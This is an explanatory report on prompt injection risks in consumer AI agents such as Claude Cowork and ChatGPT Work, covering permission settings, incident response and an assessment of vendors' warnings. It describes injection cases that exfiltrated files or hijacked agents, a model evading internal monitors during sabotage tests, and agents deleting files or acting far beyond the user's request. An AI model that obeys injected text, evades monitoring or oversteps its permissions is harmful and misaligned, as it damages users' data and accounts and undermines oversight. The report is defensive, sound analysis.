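Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers might have read more carefully if their own files had been at stake. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation if five out of six testers missed the command early on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging each step and foreseeing its consequences.

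The study doesn't show whether people would notice an agent that an injection has redirected, because Anthropic only swapped the text of the prompt. An injection might be harder to notice than swapped text, since an attacker can make a request look like part of the task, as Zenity did when its injected agent added Google Drive to a plausible plan.

Frequent permission prompts can also drive people to turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Automatic approval that the user had chosen contributed to the damage in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a model-based reviewer that users have little or no control over.

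Some decisions are easier to make before the task starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for an agent in advance, but 114 of their 140 rules only told it to ask for approval. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under these rules. A rule of "never" for private data would have blocked all the overreach in that category without stopping any action the task required. In Cowork, a user can apply such a rule to a connector tool by setting it to "Blocked".

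Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans, so it is sensible to ask first for a plan that lists the folders, sites and recipients involved.

Manual approval suits short jobs where the user will read every request. For a long job, auto mode is probably safer than manual approval by a tired user, provided that tools which send, pay or share are blocked or set to "Always ask". Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. Neither "Skip all approvals" nor full access is a good way to avoid approval prompts.

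### Can a user catch an attack by watching?

Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as access to files or websites they never mentioned, but doesn't expect them to check every command. For Chrome, it also advises watching for an agent that suddenly discusses unrelated topics or asks for sensitive information unprompted.

Watching the agent can work when it is slow. In Collins's test, ChatGPT took two and a half minutes to open InDesign, a design program, and create a blank page. A user who saw it open a mail program instead would have time to stop it. Code runs far too fast for the user to step in, as with the script that deleted about 540 files a second. Anthropic concedes that Claude could act on an injection before the user notices.

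The user may also not see what the agent is doing. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default when it controls the screen, so the user can carry on with something else. The "Full control" setting makes Claude take over the screen, which is less convenient but easier to watch.

The warning signs mostly help users spot clumsy attacks. An agent that secretly uploads data and then gives a normal summary shows none of them, and the attackers in Gray Swan's competition had to keep clues out of the final answer. After a sensitive task, the user should check the list of actions and the accounts involved as well as the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that, in ordinary use, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This may be a better use of their attention, but it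 doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

OpenAI also uses software to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour. Software doesn't tire as people do, but it can also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

### Tasks that run unattended

A scheduled task may need approval when nobody is there to give it. Cowork runs these tasks in the cloud, even when the user's computer is off, and each has its own approval mode. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, a task that needs an "Always ask" tool may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The user can instead choose "Allow for all scheduled runs", but this approves future actions before anyone knows what the agent will have read when it takes them.

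An agent that summarises the inbox every morning reads text from strangers. If the tool for sending mail is set to "Always allow" and has no destructive label, a hostile email could make the agent send a message that neither a person nor the automatic check has reviewed. The summary doesn't require sending anything, so the user can block that tool without affecting the task.

Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or use sensitive files. It also recommends starting with low-risk tasks, reviewing the results after each run and pausing tasks that are no longer needed. Cowork itself blocks scheduled tasks from using accounts linked through Claude's personal finance feature.

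Claude Code has a similar feature called routines. Anthropic says they run without approval prompts, so the user has to set limits through the connectors and environment a routine can use. Anthropic also says a routine's saved instructions don't count as consent to particular actions during a run.

### What to do after a suspected injection

It is better to act on a suspicion than to wait for proof. Use a device or browser that the agent can't reach.

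1. Stop the task. Closing the laptop won't stop one that runs in the cloud, so use the web or phone app if necessary. Save the record of what the agent did before deleting anything, because a deleted Cowork task disappears from the history immediately.
2. Disconnect the agent. Quit the desktop app to cut off its access to local files, and turn off its connectors. Revoke its access in the settings of each connected service as well. In ChatGPT, remove the allowed apps and websites that OpenAI lists under Settings > Computer use and Settings > Browser.
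3. End the sessions. In every account the agent could reach, use the option to sign out on all devices. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT Work's cloud browser keeps its signed-in session on a computer at OpenAI, so signing out on a laptop may not end it.
4. Change the passwords, starting with email, and check the recovery address and phone number. Replace any passwords or access keys that were in files the agent could read, and call the bank if payment details may have leaked.
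5. Check what the agent sent or changed. Look at sent and deleted mail, forwarding rules, orders, posts and shared files. Remove unknown people from shared files, since a new password won't cut off their access.
6. Look for anything that could restart the attack. Review stored memory, scheduled tasks, skills and plugins, and delete entries you don't recognise. Check Cowork's folder instructions too, because Claude can update them on its own during a session. Move the suspicious email or file out of the agent's reach, but keep a copy as evidence.
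7. Report the incident to the agent's maker through the app's feedback function, and include the record from step 1. Warn anyone whose data may have leaked or who received a message from the agent.

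## How well vendors' warnings match the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn users about the dangers of their agents, and these warnings are mostly accurate, but they can be too vague to help users judge the risk. For example, Anthropic tells Cowork users that the chances of an attack are "non-zero", which would be true whether attackers hijacked the agent once in a million attempts or once in every two.

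### Splitting a warning into claims

A warning is easier to judge one claim at a time. Five questions cover most of what a user needs to know:

1. How likely is the harm? A useful answer gives a rate, its unit and the settings under which somebody measured it.
2. How bad could it be? A phrase like "unintended actions" covers both a misnamed file and an emptied inbox.
3. Which channel does the claim cover? A safeguard on the file tools may not apply under screen control.
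4. What can the user do? Good advice would have stopped at least some of the documented failures, and an ordinary person can follow it.
5. Who is responsible if something goes wrong?

The user can then compare each claim with known incidents and measurements. A claim is accurate if this evidence supports it, too weak if the evidence shows a danger that a reader wouldn't expect from the wording, and too strong if it overstates the protection or the harm. Some claims are untestable because nobody has published evidence that could settle them.

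### What Anthropic changed on its Cowork page

When Anthropic announced Cowork on January 12, 2026, it called agent safety "still an active area of development in the industry" and recommended taking precautions. Willison quoted the announcement that day, along with four tips from Anthropic's help page. The full copy of that page closest to the launch text is from February 10, and it contains the same four tips. The table compares that copy with the page as it stood in late November.

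| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | "Non-zero" | "Non-zero" |
| How bad | Claude can permanently delete files in connected folders | Adds that Claude can make mistakes, and gives the example of a hidden order to transfer $1,000 |
| Which channel | Websites, emails, documents, the Chrome extension and desktop extensions | Adds screen control, scheduled tasks, plugins, and data passing between Excel and PowerPoint |
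| What the user can do | Five numbered tips | Ten numbered tips, including when to switch to manual approval |
| Who is responsible | The user, with four examples | The user, with six examples |

The biggest improvement is that Anthropic now explains the limits of its safeguards. In February, it listed two safeguards, training and classifiers, without giving the limits of either. In November, it listed six and explained that cloud isolation doesn't limit what Claude reads or does, and that the rules on outgoing traffic don't apply to connectors or the Chrome extension. Users can act on these statements, and they fit the evidence, since the sandbox was working when PromptArmor stole a file through Cowork in January.

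Anthropic still makes one safeguard look stronger than it is. In its November list of safety measures, it says Cowork needs the user's permission before permanently deleting "any files". It adds further down, where readers can easily miss it, that this protection doesn't cover screen control. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, a university guide from August 2026, describes Cowork as "always requiring your permission before permanently deleting files". The exception may not have been on Anthropic's page when Dartmouth wrote this, but someone who read only the November list would believe the same thing.

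The advice on backups is also easy to overlook. Both versions recommend backing up important files, but they do so under a heading about protection from malicious attackers. Readers who don't expect to be attacked may skip that section, although they need backups just as much in case Claude makes a mistake.

Anthropic hasn't changed its sentence about "non-zero" chances, even though its measurements have changed a lot. The wording is also ambiguous, because "the chances of an attack" could mean the chance that someone attacks or the chance that an attack works. Anthropic can't know how likely a particular user is to be attacked, but it has measured how often attacks work. It could write, for instance, that attackers hijacked Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, and in 1 of 14 under screen control.

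Both versions of the page advise users to give Claude internet access only to sites they trust. This would keep the agent away from some hostile pages, but it doesn't protect against strangers' text on a trusted site, such as an email in Gmail. In February, Anthropic described Claude's default network access as "intentionally restricted", although PromptArmor had got a file out through those defaults nearly four weeks earlier. Neither version warns that an attacker may have an account at a permitted address.

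The page isn't a complete list of the protections either. Willison had learned from a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that the tool for fetching web pages summarises them partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't mention this in either version of the page, so a user could underestimate that protection.

In February, Anthropic held users responsible for published content, purchases, data that Claude accesses or changes, and compliance with other sites' terms. As the product has grown, Anthropic has extended the responsibility clause to scheduled tasks, which may run unwatched, and screen control, which has no sandbox. The clause covers everything Claude does on the user's behalf and doesn't distinguish between a careless instruction, Claude's own mistake and a stranger's attack. It states Anthropic's position, but a help page doesn't determine who would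 bear a loss in a legal dispute.

### OpenAI's warnings about Atlas

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended using the agent in signed-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He also said OpenAI had prioritised systems for quickly identifying and blocking prompt injection attack campaigns. The security blog post *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (mbgsec, 2025) dismissed this focus on blocking as "a PR strategy", because attackers can generate new working prompts automatically. The criticism is fair if the defence blocks one wording at a time. By December, OpenAI was also retraining the agent on the attacks it found, which could help against related wordings.

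OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) introduced the problem to the public as "a frontier security challenge". On December 22, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but said it was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could keep reducing the risk.

These two claims are compatible, since a risk can shrink for years without reaching zero. Both are hard to test. Failed attacks can't refute the first claim, because a later attack might succeed. To test the second, outsiders would need to know how many users attackers harmed before and after each update, and OpenAI gave no such figures.

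OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to online scams fits in that attackers keep adapting, but it may understate the risk. People differ in which scams they fall for, while many users' agents run on the same model, so text that hijacks one agent may also work on many others.

In the December post, OpenAI was specific about the possible damage, which included forwarding a sensitive email, sending money, and deleting files in the cloud. It also gave users three pieces of advice:

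- Use logged-out mode, or limit which sites the agent can sign in to. This is the most dependable of the three, because a hijacked agent can't misuse an account it can't reach.
- Check confirmation requests carefully. This helps when a request shows what will really happen, but many don't.
- Give narrow instructions, and avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate the risk. The victim in Zenity's attack on Claude had asked only for a summary of recent emails, which is already fairly narrow.

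OpenAI later added an "Elevated Risk" label to features that involve outside network access or expanded permissions, according to AINews' *How OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk Labels Change ChatGPT Security*. In Codex, the label appears beside the web access setting, with an explanation of what the setting changes and what risks it could bring. Users are much more likely to see a warning there, where they make the decision, than in a blog post.

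When OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, it said the feature was "not necessary for most users". That may be right, since most people are unlikely targets for a sophisticated attacker. But outsiders can't check the claim without knowing how often ordinary users' agents encounter hostile text.

### What OpenAI explained about ChatGPT Work

A day after ChatGPT Work launched in July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the desktop version can use local files and apps "with your permission". This is accurate, but it gives little idea of how much a user can permit at once. A user who chooses full access and permission to use any app, which TechFinitive considers the riskiest combination of settings, has technically permitted whatever the agent then does.

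In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, published on August 30, Willison concentrated on the cloud version. He complained that OpenAI explains what the product is for rather than what it does, so he asked ChatGPT Work to build a website listing all its tools. It listed 223, including six he had connected himself. The browser controls were largely missing, so he also asked for copies of its skills. He received 44, one of which explained how the browser worked. A model's description of its own tools can contain errors, and few consumers would think to ask for one.

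Willison also found that code in the cloud version can apparently contact any internet address by default, although the user can restrict it to a list of addresses. He found that files persist in a workspace that the user's sessions share. If an attacker's text got into one of those files, an agent might read it again in a later, unrelated task.

Willison pointed out that ChatGPT Work combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". He wanted OpenAI to explain how it protects these sessions against prompt injection, and guessed that it uses the same Auto-review as Codex.

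*Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, supports part of his complaint. It notes that most of OpenAI's security documentation is filed under Codex, a coding tool. According to Harmonic, the Codex documents don't spell out the risks of Work's connectors, the websites it publishes, or helper agents that run on OpenAI's servers outside the local sandbox. OpenAI does explain Auto-review for the desktop app and some approvals in the cloud browser, but a consumer has to piece the explanation together from documents for two products.

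### Whether a system card counts as a warning

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on July 9, the day it launched ChatGPT Work. The card opens with the six points OpenAI considered most important. The first is mainly about cybersecurity, but it ends with the finding that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. Reports of deleted home folders began the next day.

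In the section on destructive actions, OpenAI also disclosed that it had deployed earlier models with extra instructions designed to keep them from overwriting data. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without relying on "extra cautious prompting", because it also wanted them to work more independently. OpenAI judged that Sol was still strong at avoiding overwrites. Nobody has shown that this change contributed to the deletions.

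The card is a good disclosure, because OpenAI reported an unfavourable result in it before the losses became public. But it fails the fourth question as a consumer warning, because OpenAI reported the overreach without advising users to make a backup or avoid full access. Someone who opens ChatGPT Work to tidy a folder also has little reason to look for a long technical report first.

Even a reader who found the card could easily look at one score and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had solved prompt injection. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known prompt injections that arrived through connectors, but 0.910 on a set of stronger attacks against search and other tools.

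System cards can still help consumers through the journalists and reviewers who read them. But the finding justified a plain warning beside the full-access setting, saying that the new model was more likely to do things the user hadn't asked for. After the losses, OpenAI began guiding users towards safer permission settings.

### What outsiders concluded

Outside experts were blunter than vendors in 2025. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and that most developers seemed to be pretending the problem didn't exist (quoted in Willison, 2025). That accusation fits OpenAI less well after its statements from October to December.

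In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a position close to OpenAI's, warning that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely because language models don't separate instructions from data. It advised developers to design systems that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This leaves much of the work to developers, who can change a product's permissions for all its users.

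Asked about OpenAI's approach, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that automated searches for attacks can catch obvious failures but don't change the underlying problem (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Until agents have clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow, he said, it is reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users.

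All of these judgements came before the 2026 measurements and none includes an attack success rate, so they show why nobody could guarantee safety but not how often attacks work on today's products. They are still right about the lack of a guarantee, because the systems that offer one under stated assumptions, such as SPIDES, are research designs.

### Whether near-zero results make the warnings out of date

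The Decoder contrasted Anthropic's report of zero successful attacks on Opus 5 in the browser with OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be solved. If attacks now almost always fail, a warning from early 2026 may put people off useful tasks that are fairly safe. Repeating the same warning while the product improves also gives people a reason to stop reading it.

A public challenge supports this view. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, though they cost him $500 in model use and got his Google account suspended for receiving too many emails. If the attempts had been independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 0.05%.

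The attack attempts weren't independent, because they all targeted the same agent under the same standing instructions. Those instructions forbade the agent to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. The challenge also tested only one channel, and the same model did much worse in Anthropic's tests when it controlled a screen.

Anthropic was also confident enough to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, as Willison noted in August. But on its Cowork help page, Anthropic still tells users to watch for suspicious actions, which suggests that it doesn't expect automatic checks to catch everything.

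One reason to keep the warnings is that the browser result doesn't cover screen control, skills from strangers or accidental deletion.

A lower success rate also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Expected loss is roughly n × p × L, where n is the number of attacks an agent encounters, p is the share that succeed and L is the average loss from each success. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss stays the same if the agent encounters ten times as many attacks, or if the user connects accounts in which each successful attack does ten times the damage.

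More capable models could raise L. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, then walking away from his computer. The model opened browser windows, worked out how to take screenshots of them, edited the application's templates and wrote a small web server to collect measurements, all for a two-line fix. There was no attacker, but Willison was alarmed by what the model could do with malicious instructions, even if it was more likely to be suspicious of them. He was running it in Claude Code without a sandbox, so it had more freedom than code running in Cowork's cloud.

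The new results support more specific warnings. A user with auto mode on who wants help comparing printers in a browser needs less caution than someone about to allow screen control or install a stranger's skill. Describing the risk as "non-zero" in all three cases reassures the first user too little and doesn't warn the other two enough.

### Whether users can carry the burden

In January, Willison said Anthropic was honest about the lack of guarantees, but he thought it unfair to ask ordinary users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Later evidence supports his objection. Professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and an attacker can hide behind a normal-looking summary.

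Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, doubted that average users had learned to avoid computer viruses. He thought protection had worked much better on phones, where the system tightly restricts what software can do. If agents follow the same pattern, tighter limits on what they can do will protect more people than improved advice to users.

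The makers also promote these agents to people with no background in security. Latent Space called ChatGPT Work "the Agent for a Billion Users". Some of the promotion conflicts with the warnings. Anthropic advises against giving Cowork access to financial documents, but its suggested tasks include turning receipts into an expense report, collecting invoices from vendor portals and sorting a Downloads folder, where many people have bank statements they have forgotten about. Nick Davidov was using Cowork for a task similar to sorting a Downloads folder when it deleted his wife's photos.

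The makers have a reasonable case for disclosure and user control. Only the user knows which folder holds the sole copy of a contract or how much harm a leaked email would do. AINews reports that OpenAI wants users to decide whether and how to use risky features, instead of removing the features itself. Someone who works only with public documents would lose a lot from restrictions designed for a lawyer's files. Publishing the weaknesses also lets outsiders hold the makers to account.

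In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that the makers "are not going to save us" and that users must avoid the dangerous combination of tools themselves. This is compatible with his objection in January, because leaving a mail connector off is a single decision made in advance, while spotting a hidden attack requires expertise and constant attention.

It is fair to ask users to make a backup, connect a small folder or use a logged-out browser, provided the vendor explains how. It is much less fair to rely on them to notice an attack while it is happening.

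Anthropic's advice to build trust gradually, "like you would with a new colleague", partly matches the evidence. Starting with low-stakes tasks limits the damage from early mistakes. But a colleague who handles a small inbox carefully will probably do the same with a large one, and an agent may not. Summer Yue's agent worked carefully on a small inbox but failed to do so on a large one.

The makers' case that users are responsible for the access they grant is weakest when the default setting is the risky one. For example, when Cowork's built-in browser offers to import cookies, it preselects every site in the list. A user who accepts the list has made a choice, but Anthropic made most of that choice by preselecting the sites. A maker that wants users to take responsibility should give the agent little access by default and let users add more.

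### Claims and verdicts

The table gives a verdict on each of the main claims as of December 2026.

| Maker and claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the chances of an attack are "non-zero" | Success rates differ widely by channel and setting, and Anthropic has measured many of them | Too weak |
| Anthropic: isolation doesn't limit what Claude reads or does | A file left a working sandbox in January, and connectors and browsers bypass the sandbox altogether | Accurate |
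| Anthropic: classifiers flag potential injections "before they can affect behavior" | Detectors miss some attacks, and Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in Claude Code | Too strong |
| Anthropic: Cowork needs permission before permanently deleting any files | The protection doesn't cover screen control | Too strong |
| Anthropic: give internet access only to sites you trust | Trusted sites carry strangers' text, and attackers can have accounts at permitted addresses | Too weak |
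| Anthropic: monitor Claude for suspicious actions | Testers missed most dangerous commands, and attackers can hide the signs | Too strong as a safeguard |
| Anthropic: the user is responsible for all of Claude's actions | This is a statement of policy that no measurement can confirm | Untestable |
| OpenAI: prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved | No consumer product has shown otherwise, though nobody can test a forecast without an end date | Accurate so far |
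| OpenAI: finding and fixing attacks quickly reduces real-world risk | OpenAI gave no figures for harm before and after its updates | Untestable |
| OpenAI: most users don't need Lockdown Mode | Nobody has published how often ordinary users' agents meet hostile text | Untestable |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Work uses local files and apps with the user's permission | One setting can permit almost everything, including deletion without a prompt | Too weak |
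| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, but rarely | OpenAI saw a similar increase in its staff's use, and reports of deleted files followed, but they give no failure rate | Accurate on the increase, untestable on how rare it is for consumers |
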